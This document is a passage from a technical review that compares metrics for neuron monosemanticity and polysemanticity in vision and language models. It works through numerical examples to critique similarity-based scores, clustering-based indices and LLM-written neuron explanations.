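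A longer list of concepts might solve this, but it can also divide concepts too finely. If 120 of a list's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, the class selectivity of a neuron that responds only to dogs falls from 1 to 0.79, and the neuron would count as polysemantic under a rule that allows only one matching label. But a finer list may sometimes help. Härle and colleagues suggest that toxicity might be easier to isolate if they divided it into concepts such as hate speech and profanity.

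Adding labels reduces one kind of error but increases another. Researchers would need to know which concepts are separate before they could add only the helpful labels.

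## Scoring how alike the activating inputs are

If a neuron detects one thing, the inputs that activate it should resemble each other. Researchers can measure this resemblance without a list of concepts, so they don't have to guess in advance what a neuron might respond to. The formula that Zimmermann and colleagues used to replace human participants already relied on this idea. More recent scores apply it directly to monosemanticity, usually with the same recipe:

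1. Run a dataset through the network and record how strongly each input activates the neuron.
2. Keep only the inputs with the strongest activations, or keep them all and give more weight to those with higher activations.
3. Pass each input through a second network, which turns it into an embedding.
4. Measure how similar the embeddings in each pair are, and take the average.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they point away from each other.

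### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, mainly studied CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions. They wanted to know whether the latents of sparse autoencoders were more monosemantic than CLIP's own neurons. Let a_n be a neuron's activation on image n, rescaled so that its lowest activation in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Let s_nm be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images n and m. The MonoSemanticity score is

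MS = Σ_{n<m} a_n a_m s_nm / Σ_{n<m} a_n a_m.

The score is a weighted average of the similarity between pairs of images, in which a pair gets a large weight only if both images activate the neuron strongly. Pach and colleagues used weights because neurons differ in how specialised they are, which makes it hard to choose a fixed number of top images to compare. They measured similarity using embeddings from DINOv2, a vision model trained on images without captions.

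In a test of the score against human judgement, people saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and chose the set that looked more similar and more focused on one thing. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement ranged from 56.6% when the two neurons' scores differed by less than 0.1 to 100% when they differed by more than 0.8. This is good evidence that the score tracks how alike the images look, but weaker evidence about the number of meanings, because the question was partly about similarity.

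*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that the best neuron in each CLIP layer it tested scored 0.01. In autoencoders with as many latents as the layer had neurons, the best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86. With 64 times as many latents, the best one always scored 1.00. But the best of 49,000 latents will tend to beat the best of 768 even if the typical latent is no better. An earlier version of the paper gives the averages, which are much lower. For one type of autoencoder on the last layer, they were 0.16 at the original width, 0.23 at four times that width and 0.13 at 64 times.

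The lowest score for a latent in the widest of these autoencoders was −0.12. The average similarity among n equally weighted images cannot fall below −1/(n − 1), so this score must come from the equivalent of nine images or fewer. A latent that fires on just a few nearly identical photographs could also get a perfect score.

CLIP's own neurons all had almost the same score, averaging 0.0135 with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004 in each layer. It would be odd if they were all equally polysemantic, and the rescaling may be a simpler explanation. These "neurons" were coordinates of a hidden vector, which can be negative. Suppose one of them outputs 4 on ten pictures of parrots, −4 on one other image and 0 on the remaining 989. Rescaling turns these values into 1, 0 and 0.5, so the parrots make up only 2% of the total weight. If the parrots all look alike and other pairs have a similarity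 of 0, the score is about 0.0004. An autoencoder latent that outputs 4 on the same ten parrots and 0 on everything else would score 1, although it has the same top ten images as the neuron. Much of the measured gap between neurons and latents may therefore come from latents being exactly zero on most images.

### Lopsided mixtures and loose concepts

Average similarity can score a polysemantic neuron higher than a neuron with one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly on 90 identical cat images and 10 identical car images, and the cat and car embeddings are at right angles. About 81% of random pairs are two cats and about 1% are two cars. These pairs have a similarity of 1 and the rest have a similarity of 0, so the mean is about 0.82. Suppose a second neuron detects only furniture, which is a looser concept, and its images have a mean similarity of 0.6. The furniture neuron scores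 lower than the first neuron even though it has only one meaning.

No cut-off can fix this, because any cut-off that accepts the furniture neuron also accepts the other one. More generally, if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, each of which always looks the same, its score is roughly

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …,

where each p is one thing's share of the activating inputs. Two equally common meanings give 0.5. A neuron with two meanings beats the furniture neuron whenever one of them accounts for more than about 72% of its inputs.

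In the MonoSemanticity score, p is a share of the total activation instead. A neuron that fires on equal numbers of cats and cars, but nine times as strongly on the cats, would also score 0.82. This is reasonable if weak activations hardly matter, but the SoLU experiment showed that they sometimes matter.

Some evidence suggests that real latents for broad concepts get low scores. Pach and colleagues trained an autoencoder on wildlife photographs, with latents in five nested groups. It had to reconstruct the activations as well as possible from the first three latents alone, from the first 16 alone, and so on, which encourages the early latents to represent broad concepts. The average score rose from 0.06 in the first group to 0.24 in the last. The species in a latent's top images also tended to be more closely related in the later groups. A latent for all birds could therefore score lower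 than a latent for one family of birds, even though each has a single meaning.

### Comparing clusters

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use two scores in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They take the images that activate a neuron most, crop each to the part that drove the activation, and embed the crops. Their clarity score is the plain average of the cosine similarities between all pairs of embeddings, so the cat-and-car neuron again scores 0.82 and the furniture neuron 0.6.

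For the polysemanticity score, they sort the embeddings into two clusters and add up the embeddings in each. The score is one minus the clarity of the two sums. With only two vectors, clarity is just the cosine between them, so

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(sum of cluster 1, sum of cluster 2).

If the clusters are cats and cars, the sums are at right angles and the score is 1, whatever the proportions. For the furniture neuron, suppose 30 images are split into two clusters of 15, and every pair of images has a similarity of 0.6. Adding up the embeddings largely cancels the differences between individual images, so the two sums point in nearly the same direction. Their cosine is 0.96, which gives a polysemanticity score of 0.04, so the measure correctly ranks the furniture neuron as less polysemantic than the cat-and-car neuron.

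However, because the measure ignores proportions, the score is still 1 when 29 of the top images show cats and one stray image shows a car. The measure also works poorly for faceted neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to cutlery, and its top images are 15 knives and 15 forks. If images of the same utensil have a similarity of 0.9 and a knife and a fork have a similarity of 0.3, the neuron scores 0.67.

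In the user study of this measure, participants saw 20 image patches from a neuron and said whether they contained one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme. Some questions mixed images from two clear neurons, and Dreyer and colleagues used these to exclude careless participants. They report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and human judgements. The polysemanticity score predicted the answers better than clarity did. This study is a more relevant test than asking which images look more alike, because participants judged how many themes there were.

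When the same team applied the two scores to small image classifiers it had trained in different ways, the average polysemanticity score ranged from 67% to 92%, which is not the share of neurons that were polysemantic. The two scores could also disagree. A network trained to distinguish 26 classes had higher clarity than one trained only to tell animals from objects (44% against 37%), but also higher polysemanticity (92% against 85%). A researcher would therefore conclude that the harder task made neurons more monosemantic if they used only clarity, but the opposite if they used only polysemanticity.

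### Dependence on the embedding

All these scores depend on the network that produces the embeddings. In the earlier version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the same CLIP neurons, scored on the same images, averaged 0.01 with embeddings from DINOv2 but 0.48 with embeddings from a smaller CLIP model. A cut-off of 0.4 would reject all of these neurons with the DINOv2 embeddings and accept all of them with the CLIP embeddings.

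Most of this difference arises because some networks give all images fairly similar embeddings. Filus and Pokuciński measured the average similarity between two images as 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for another vision-language model called BLIP2, and 0.07 for DINOv3. MonoSemanticity scores computed from these models' embeddings followed the same order.

One could correct for this by subtracting a baseline b, the average similarity between unrelated images, and rescaling:

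corrected score = (MS − b) / (1 − b).

The average score of CLIP's own neurons is a rough estimate of b. With this estimate, the average score of the autoencoder with as many latents as the last layer has neurons changes from 0.16 to 0.15 with DINOv2 and from 0.59 to 0.21 with CLIP. Comparisons are less sensitive to the choice of embedding than absolute scores. The autoencoders scored higher than the original neurons with either embedding, and the two versions of the score matched people's judgments about equally often.

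The correction does not help when two embeddings disagree about which things are alike. A network that learned from captions might place a knife near a fork because people mention them together, while one that learned only from images might place the fork near a rake. The first would give a higher score to a neuron for cutlery, and the second to a neuron for things with prongs. An embedding can also group things that the network under study has to distinguish. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a fish, which are similar in meaning but could have very different functions in a network that tells the two animals apart.

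The embedding therefore supplies the division of the world into concepts that a definition of polysemanticity needs. It may be a good division for everyday photographs. In another of Dreyer and colleagues' studies, participants saw three sets of images, two from one neuron and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. They succeeded 85.6% of the time, while a comparison of embeddings succeeded more than 97% of the time. (The participants were paid online workers, who may have been in a hurry.)

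Specialised fields may lack a suitable embedding. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin images to study a melanoma classifier, and suggested that researchers without such a model could take embeddings from the network under study. Using the network's own embeddings makes the test partly circular, because a neuron's top inputs could have similar embeddings whatever the neuron detects, as in the BERT experiment.

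Pach and colleagues restricted their score to images because a word's meaning is often unclear without the surrounding sentence. They left a version for text to future work.

### Doing without an outside embedding

Filus and Pokuciński designed the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS) to need neither concept labels nor an outside embedding. They named it after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who proposed in 1977 that the similarity of two objects depends on the properties they share and the properties that only one of them has. TMS uses an autoencoder's latents as the properties. An image has a property if the corresponding latent is above its average activation in training. If B_i is the set of properties of image i, the similarity between two images is

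J(i, j) = (latents in both B_i and B_j) / (latents in either).

A latent's score is the average similarity of up to 1,000 sampled pairs of images that have the latent as a property. For example, two images with ten properties each, six of them shared, have 14 distinct properties between them, so their similarity is 6/14, or about 0.43.

TMS was tested on autoencoders for DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2 and compared with the MonoSemanticity score, which was computed from each model's own embeddings. For DINOv3, the two scores usually ranked latents in a similar order, with correlations above 0.75 for 16 of the 18 autoencoders. For CLIP, the correlations ranged from 0.22 to 0.90. In one case where the scores disagreed, a DINOv3 latent fired on a mix of animals, textures, boats and food, while another latent fired on islands and musical instruments. The first had a lower TMS than the second (0.05 versus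 0.12) but a higher MonoSemanticity score.

Filus and Pokuciński also tested whether the scores predicted the effect of removing latents. They trained a simple classifier to recognise 100 classes from an autoencoder's latents, then removed the latents that mattered most for a class and measured the loss of accuracy. Across the CLIP autoencoders, average TMS correlated at 0.86 with the loss from removing four latents, compared with 0.65 for the MonoSemanticity score. For DINOv3 and BLIP2, the MonoSemanticity score did slightly better when four latents were removed. These correlations compare whole autoencoders, so they do not show that either score is right about a particular latent.

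TMS also has a minimum value that depends on how many latents are active at once, because any two images in the comparison share at least the latent being scored. If each image has ten active latents and they share no others, their similarity is 1/19, or about 0.05. With 64 active latents it is 1/127, or about 0.01. This minimum matters because TMS values are often low, averaging 0.084 in one of the autoencoders. Among autoencoders that kept a fixed number of latents active per image, those with ten scored clearly higher than those with 32 or 64, and the higher minimum may explain part of the difference.

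During training, TMS typically rose, fell and then settled for the DINOv3 autoencoders, while for BLIP2 it declined without an initial rise. Filus and Pokuciński conclude that monosemanticity develops in phases. But training changes all the latents together, so a latent's TMS can change because the other latents did. The DINOv3 result is more convincing because the MonoSemanticity score, which uses embeddings that stayed fixed during training, followed a similar path there.

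The same dependence affects comparisons between finished autoencoders. Suppose a poodle and a beagle both activate latents for dogs, fur and four legs, and each also activates one latent that the other does not. They share three of five latents, so their similarity is 0.6. If a larger autoencoder splits "fur" into "curly fur" and "short fur", the two dogs share only two of six latents, and their similarity falls to 0.33. The dog latent gets a lower score although it still fires on the same images.

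Removing the outside embedding therefore leaves the problem in the autoencoder, whose latents now determine which images count as alike. In an extreme case, ten latents might fire together on cats and cars and nothing else, with no other latents active on those images. Every pair of images would then have identical properties, and all ten latents would get a perfect score. Filus and Pokuciński suggest checking for such cases by measuring how much the embeddings of the activating images vary, which makes the test depend on an embedding again.

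TMS is also still an average over pairs. If the 90 cats all have the same ten properties, the 10 cars all have another ten, and cats and cars share only the latent being scored, its score is about 0.83.

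## Counting separate groups among the activating inputs

The average similarity between pairs of activating inputs can be higher for a neuron that responds mostly to cats and occasionally to cars than for one that detects only furniture. One way to avoid this problem is to check whether the inputs fall into more than one group, however similar they are on average. Researchers usually turn each input into a vector, cluster the vectors, and treat two or more well-separated clusters as a sign that the neuron is polysemantic.

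### Groups that appear by chance

In the most common algorithm, k-means, the researcher chooses a number k, and the algorithm finds k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It returns k clusters even if the vectors form a single cloud. Researchers therefore also measure how well the clusters separate, often with the silhouette score. If a is an input's average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

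s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The average over all inputs is close to 1 when the clusters are tight and far apart.

Ungrouped inputs can still have a high silhouette. Suppose a neuron's top images differ only in brightness and are spread evenly from dark to light. With k = 2, k-means cuts the range in half, and the average silhouette is about 0.63, although there is no gap anywhere. But if every image were equally far from every other, a and b would be equal and the silhouette would be 0. The score for ungrouped inputs therefore depends on how they are spread out, and keeping the best score from several values of k can only raise it.

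The silhouette also needs at least two clusters, so a method that picks the k with the best silhouette can never find that there is only one. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) chooses the number of clusters this way before proposing a concept for each. *DUNE* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, leaves out ambiguous points and does not need a preset number of clusters. *SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, ICML 2026) also criticises preset numbers and sets the number separately for each neuron. These methods make the choice of k less arbitrary, but a researcher still has to check whether similar clusters would have appeared by chance.

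To judge whether a silhouette score indicates separate groups, one can generate many artificial sets of points with the same size and spread as the real data but no groups, cluster them in the same way, and compare the scores. If the artificial sets average 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.02, a silhouette of 0.63 is unremarkable and one of 0.80 is strong evidence of groups. The artificial points also need to match the overall shape of the real data. Images that vary mainly in brightness would easily score higher than round clouds of points, even if the images had no groups.

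### Using the neuron's own weights

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, avoids relying on an outside network to decide which inputs are alike. If a neuron receives the numbers h and has weights w, the neuron embedding of an input is the list of their products:

e = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, h₃w₃, …).

Adding up this list is the first step in computing the neuron's activation. The distance between two inputs is one minus the cosine of the angle between their neuron embeddings.

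For example, suppose a neuron has weights (1, 1, 0) and receives (3, 0, 5) from one input and (0, 3, 5) from another. Both produce a weighted sum of 3. The distance between the two input vectors is only 0.26 because they share a large third number, but the neuron gives that number zero weight. The neuron embeddings are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0), and the distance between them is 1.

Foote's clustering algorithm starts with each example in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the average distance between clusters exceeds 0.5. Unlike k-means with a preset k, it can end with a single cluster. Foote ran 10,000 texts through the language model GPT-2 small and, for each neuron, kept up to 100 examples that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum. One neuron had six clusters, two of which concerned numbers of events. Another had a common behaviour and a rare one,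 with almost 50 times as many examples of the common one.

The second neuron shows why the number of examples matters. If a researcher drew examples at random in that proportion, the rare behaviour would be missing from 74% of samples of 15, 37% of samples of 50 and 14% of samples of 100. Many tests use 50 examples or fewer, so they would often count only one group in such a neuron.

Across GPT-2 small, multiplying by the weights reduced the typical distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and increased the distance between them from 0.63 to 0.73. This is evidence that neuron embeddings separate examples better than the original vectors do. It is weaker evidence that the clusters are real, because the algorithm searches for tight, separate clusters and Foote did not compare the results with a chance baseline.

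The products also depend on the choice of axes, which is largely arbitrary for the vectors that GPT-2's neurons receive, as it is for word embeddings. Suppose we rotate the first two axes in the example by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match. The weights become (√2, 0, 0) and the inputs become (2.12, −2.12, 5) and (2.12, 2.12, 5). The neuron's activations stay the same, but both neuron embeddings are now (3, 0, 0), so the distance between them falls from 1 to 0. Foote argues that using the model's own representation reduces the risk of adding structure that does not reflect its computation, but the choice of axes can add such structure. This is less of a problem when the neuron's inputs are themselves neurons, since an activation function then gives the axes a special role.

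Foote also used neuron embeddings to train a sparse autoencoder on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a penalty for latents that responded to inputs with different embeddings. The typical mean distance between a latent's inputs fell from 0.21 to 0.08. But the share of latents active on each input rose from 2.4% to 9.1%, and replacing the original activations with the autoencoder's output reduced accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. The fall in distance is hard to interpret because training directly penalised distance. Foote speculates that the latents came to represent single, broader features.

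### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to build chance baselines into the score. They studied ResNet-50, an image classifier whose neurons are channels, meaning that the network applies each one at every position in the image. For each channel, they took the 50 image patches that activated it most and embedded them with CLIP. They clustered the embeddings with k-means, trying two to five clusters, and computed three scores:

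- S is the best average silhouette.
- Q measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they match perfectly.
- D measures how clearly CLIP can name each cluster. It is the cluster's similarity to the best-matching text prompt minus its similarity to the second best, averaged over clusters.

For each score X, they estimated the mean μ and standard deviation σ expected by chance and calculated

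X̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(X − μ)/σ)).

The index is the product Ŝ × Q̂ × D̂. A neuron exactly at chance scores 0.5 on each part and 0.125 overall. Gupta and Kumar compare the multiplication to a logical AND, but it is more lenient. A neuron that scores 1, 1 and 0.5 gets 0.50 overall even though the third part is at chance, almost the same as the 0.51 for a neuron that scores 0.8 on every part.

The index separated real channels from the chance baseline very well. A randomly chosen real channel outscored a randomly chosen baseline channel 98.7% of the time in the last stage of the network and 94.0% of the time in the stage before it. The silhouette part of the index alone reached 100% in the last stage.

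The silhouette result is puzzling, because the chance baseline for S consists of randomly rotated copies of the same embeddings. Gupta and Kumar say that the rotations destroy the geometric structure, but a rotation preserves every distance, and the silhouette depends only on distances. The baseline should therefore get the same score as the real data, apart from small variations in how k-means starts, and Ŝ should be about 0.5 for every channel, however well its patches cluster. Something other than the baseline as described must have produced the near-perfect separation. The baseline for Q is more sensible because it shuffles the cluster labels, which removes any relation to the classes.

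Even with a working baseline for S, beating chance would not show that a neuron has several meanings. Suppose a dog neuron's patches form one cluster of poodles and one of beagles. If the dataset treats the breeds as separate classes, Q is 1. D also doesn't help, because it doesn't compare the clusters with each other. If "dog" is the best prompt for both clusters by a margin of 0.06, D is 0.06, the same as for a neuron whose clusters match "cat" and "car" by that margin. The index did better in Gupta and Kumar's own example, where a channel that responded to dog faces had small clusters for different poses, but its low D gave it a lower index than a channel divided between column-like structures and foliage.

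They also found higher scores in the last stage of the network than in the one before. The last stage's median was above the earlier stage's 75th percentile. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth. However, the top-scoring channels in the earlier stage responded to textures such as fur, which many classes share, while those in the last stage responded to features such as dog faces and car wheels. Clusters of features like faces and wheels match class labels better and are easier to name, so Q and D could rise with depth even if the number of meanings per neuron stayed the same.

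The ranking of individual neurons was unstable. Rankings based on 50 patches had a correlation of only about 0.21 with those based on 10, and only about 0.42 with those based on 40. Changing the text encoder used for D also gave a correlation of about 0.21 between the old and new values. These figures suggest that the index is a poor guide to any particular neuron, although Gupta and Kumar describe the rankings as robust to reasonable changes in settings.

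To check that the clusters affected the neurons' activations, they chose ten high-scoring channels and replaced the patch in an image that most activated each one. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, while one from the channel's other cluster lowered it. The second result is odd for a neuron with two meanings, because both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate it most. Perhaps the surrounding image matters, and a patch of foliage activates the channel less in the middle of a building.

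### Describing the groups in words

For language models, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues compare descriptions of the clusters instead of the distances between them in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (NeurIPS 2025). They sample 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's average activations and embed them with a separate language model. K-means sorts the excerpts into five clusters, and another language model briefly describes each cluster from its 20 most activating excerpts. The polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the five descriptions, so a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron.

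Always using five clusters does less harm here than in a simple count. If a neuron has one meaning, k-means still splits its inputs into five clusters, but the descriptions should be similar and the score high. The number of clusters still has some effect on the score. Suppose a neuron has two unrelated meanings, and descriptions have a similarity of 1 if they share a meaning and 0 if they don't. If four clusters show one meaning and the fifth shows the other, six of the ten pairs match and the score is 0.6. If the split is three and two, only four pairs match and the score is 0.4.

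*NeuronScope* (2026) breaks explanations of a neuron into small pieces and clusters the pieces. For one neuron in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, this produced several well-separated clusters.

The usefulness of such scores depends on whether the descriptions are accurate. Kopf and colleagues tested this by having a language model write ten texts that fitted each description, then comparing the neuron's activations on those texts and on 1,000 control texts. The result is the probability that a fitting text activates the neuron more than a control text, so 0.5 is chance. They used about 60 units from each model.

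| Units | Average of five descriptions | Best of five descriptions | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 small autoencoder latents | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 autoencoder latents | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the best of the five descriptions, but the other methods had only one attempt each. In the preprint of *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), they also tested GPT-2 XL neurons with descriptions written for other neurons. The best of five still scored 0.65, and the average was 0.52. The real descriptions clearly scored higher, so they contain some information about the neurons. But much of their lead over the competing method comes from having five attempts, and on average they were about as good as that method's single description.

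These results also make the polysemanticity scores harder to interpret. The Gemma latents had the most similar descriptions and so appeared the most monosemantic, but their descriptions scored below chance on average. Five similar descriptions that do not fit a latent are not good evidence that it has a single meaning. The descriptions of a Llama neuron often differed from one another almost as much as randomly chosen ones. Llama's neurons may be very polysemantic, but their descriptions had an average accuracy of 0.52, so the descriptions may instead be wrong in different ways.

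To check the automated score against human judgment, Kopf and colleagues had seven participants label the five clusters of each of eight units and rate how similar the labels were from 0 to 1. They report strong agreement overall; for one neuron, the human rating was 0.40 and the automated score was 0.38. Eight units is a small sample. The participants also saw clusters that k-means had already made, so the study tested whether people and the method agree about how similar the clusters are, but not whether the clusters were the right ones.

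Unlike Gupta and Kumar, Kopf and colleagues found no consistent trend with depth. The two studies used different kinds of model and different scores, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

### Inferring the number of groups

Gupta and Kumar's *DPMI*, another paper for ICML 2026, proposes a second measure, the Dirichlet Process Polysemanticity Index, which estimates the number of groups from the data. It models the data as a mixture of bell-shaped components without fixing how many there are. In a Dirichlet process, each new point joins an existing component with probability proportional to the component's size, or starts a new one with probability proportional to a constant α. If α is 1, this rule alone produces about five components among 100 points on average. Fitting the model combines this rule with how well each component matches nearby points, so a new component must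 improve the fit enough to justify adding it.

The index then weights the number of components by how far apart they are, using the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs. This stops components that nearly coincide from counting in full, but it makes the result harder to read as a count. For example, simply multiplying the number of components by the average divergence would give two components with a divergence of 1 the same score as four with a divergence of 0.5.

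In a toy benchmark where the true degree of polysemanticity was known, the index had a rank correlation of 0.755 with it and beat seven other measures. Gupta and Kumar then tested the index on a transformer trained to do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Such networks can represent numbers as waves of different frequencies, so Fourier analysis gives independent information about what each neuron responds to. The correlation in this test was only 0.255.

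The p-value for the second result was below 10⁻⁸, but this shows only that the correlation is unlikely to be zero. With a correlation of that size, about 500 neurons are enough to produce such a p-value. A more informative figure is how often the index would put two randomly chosen neurons in the right order. If both measures follow roughly normal distributions, it would do so about 78% of the time in the toy benchmark and 59% in the arithmetic network, compared with 50% for guessing.

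The arithmetic network may be harder because its features do not correspond to separate groups of inputs. Suppose a neuron responds to a number x between 0 and 112 according to cos(2π · 3x/113). Its response is a single wave, but it fires for numbers near 0, 38, 75 and 112. Someone who clustered those numbers by size would find four groups and might call the neuron polysemantic. A neuron that adds two waves can also produce a smooth pattern with no obvious groups. Strong results on a toy benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how well the index works on a network whose features have a different structure. Language models differ from toy models in many more ways, and nobody has a list of correct answers for them to check the index against.

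This makes Gupta and Kumar's largest finding hard to interpret. Across six architectures, neurons in language models scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than neurons in vision models. If the scores are roughly normal, a random language neuron would outscore a random vision neuron about 71% of the time. The p-value was below 10⁻¹²⁹, but it reflects the large number of neurons, and the comparison between language and vision models rests on only six architectures. The difference could be real, or text and images could produce differently shaped data that the mixture model divides into different numbers of components. Gupta and Kumar call the result a "robust cross-modal law", which seems too strong given the correlation of 0.255.

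Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, suggest a way to test measures of this kind without knowing the true features. Adding a restriction can't improve the best available result, so the best autoencoder that keeps its latents below a certain level of polysemanticity must reconstruct the activations no better, or use no fewer latents, than the best one overall. A valid measure should show this trade-off in trained autoencoders. They found that no widely used measure clearly passed, and that an expensive one based on language models did worse than much simpler ones. The test can only rule measures out, because something other than polysemanticity could follow the same trade-off. Trained autoencoders may also fall short of the best possible result.

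### Two scores for the same units

Different measures can disagree completely about the same units. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) studied concept bottleneck models, which first score an image on a list of concepts and then make a prediction from those scores alone. Five of these models used automatically discovered concepts instead of human labels, so each concept was a unit whose meaning somebody had to work out afterwards.

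They first used the Concept Polysemantic Entropy score from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoE*. A vision-language model describes the image regions that activate a unit most, and a program merges phrases with similar meanings. If q_i is the share of descriptions that use phrase i and there are n phrases, the score is

−(1/log n) Σ_i q_i log q_i.

The score is 0 if every description is the same and 1 if all n phrases are equally common. Every model scored as highly polysemantic on every dataset, although earlier user studies had suggested that the models' concepts mostly had single meanings.

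The formula suggests some possible reasons. Suppose 15 regions produce five phrases, each used three times. Unless the program merges breeds of dog, the score is 1 whether the phrases name five breeds or five unrelated objects. When there are too few distinct phrases, the calculation also adds dummy phrases that each count once. Fifteen regions that all show "dog", plus one dummy phrase, would score 0.34 instead of 0.

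Alshami and colleagues replaced it with the Visual Polysemanticity Score, which uses DINOv2 embeddings of the 15 regions. They run k-means on the embeddings with two to six clusters, keep the highest silhouette score, and call a unit polysemantic if that score exceeds a threshold. A model's Visual Polysemanticity Score is the share of its units called polysemantic. They preferred this measure partly because it agreed better with the earlier user studies.

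They sensibly report results for a range of thresholds. At strict thresholds all five models looked mostly monosemantic, but at low ones some looked strongly polysemantic. When they repeated the test with two other embeddings, the same two models did best at thresholds of 0.05 and 0.10, but some rankings changed at higher thresholds. The choice of threshold can therefore change both how many polysemantic units a model seems to have and which models appear more polysemantic.

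The score has no chance baseline for choosing the threshold. The images that vary only in brightness would have a silhouette of about 0.63, so a neuron that they activate would count as polysemantic at a threshold of 0.10 or even 0.60. Real image embeddings vary in many more ways, so their silhouettes would usually be much lower, but nobody can tell from the score alone whether a single group of 15 images would score above or below 0.10.

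In a new user study, 45 participants judged 60 concepts. Their answers correlated more strongly with the visual score (0.513) than with the entropy score (0.175). This favours the visual score, but the reported p-values, 0.023 and 0.002, do not match correlations computed on the same 60 concepts. With 60 data points, the p-value would be below 0.0001 for the visual score and about 0.18 for the entropy score. The two correlations may come from different numbers of data points, which would make them hard to compare. Alshami and colleagues note that the study does not establish a significant difference between the two correlations.

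Counting groups and averaging similarity can also rank models differently. On a set of 5,000 everyday photographs, the model whose units had the most similar image regions (an average of 0.35) had 39% of its units flagged as polysemantic. Another model had an average similarity of 0.19 but a slightly smaller flagged share, 38%. Like the furniture neuron, the second model's units may respond to loose concepts that do not divide into clear groups.

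### Why groups are not meanings

Counting groups cannot distinguish a faceted neuron, such as the cutlery neuron, from a polysemantic one, even with unlimited examples, a perfect clustering algorithm and the right chance baseline. The cutlery neuron's groups of knives, forks and spoons could be as tight and as far apart as three unrelated groups, and so have the same silhouette score.

The problem is common in practice, as Foote found that many neurons in GPT-2 small had several related but distinct behaviours. Hierarchical clustering represents this better than a single count because it shows which groups merge first. For instance, knives and forks might merge at a distance of 0.4, and cats and cars at 0.8. But a researcher who wants a count has to choose where to cut the tree. A cut at 0.5 gives the cutlery neuron one meaning, while a cut at 0.3 gives it several. The cut-off therefore determines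 which groups count as "unrelated", and the clustering does not show where to put it.

One could instead ask a language model whether the groups have anything in common. PRISM does something similar when it compares descriptions, but the result depends on how the model words them. The same three groups could be described as "knives", "forks" and "spoons", which might get a fairly low similarity score, or as "cutlery for cutting", "cutlery for spearing" and "cutlery for scooping", which would probably get a high one.

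## Whether one short description predicts the neuron

The inputs that activate a cutlery neuron may form three separate groups, but the single word "cutlery" covers all of them. This suggests another criterion, that a neuron has one meaning if a short description of it lets someone predict when it fires. This criterion doesn't require choosing a list of concepts or a number of clusters, and language models can apply it to every neuron in a network.

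### Explaining and simulating a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard procedure at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, it saw five excerpts of 64 tokens each.
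2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives only the explanation and some new excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

If p_i is the predicted activation on token i, a_i is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages, the score is

score = Σ (p_i − p̄)(a_i − ā) / √( Σ (p_i − p̄)² × Σ (a_i − ā)² ).

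A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by ten does not change the score.

Most neurons rarely fire, so a neuron might not fire in a few random excerpts. Bills and colleagues therefore used ten excerpts for each score, five that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. As a check, they replaced neurons' activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that the correlation score was a reasonable substitute for this more demanding test.

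OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports about 1,700 such neurons in the published data, or 0.6% of the total. At a score of 0.8, an explanation's predictions account for 64% of the variation in the sampled activations.

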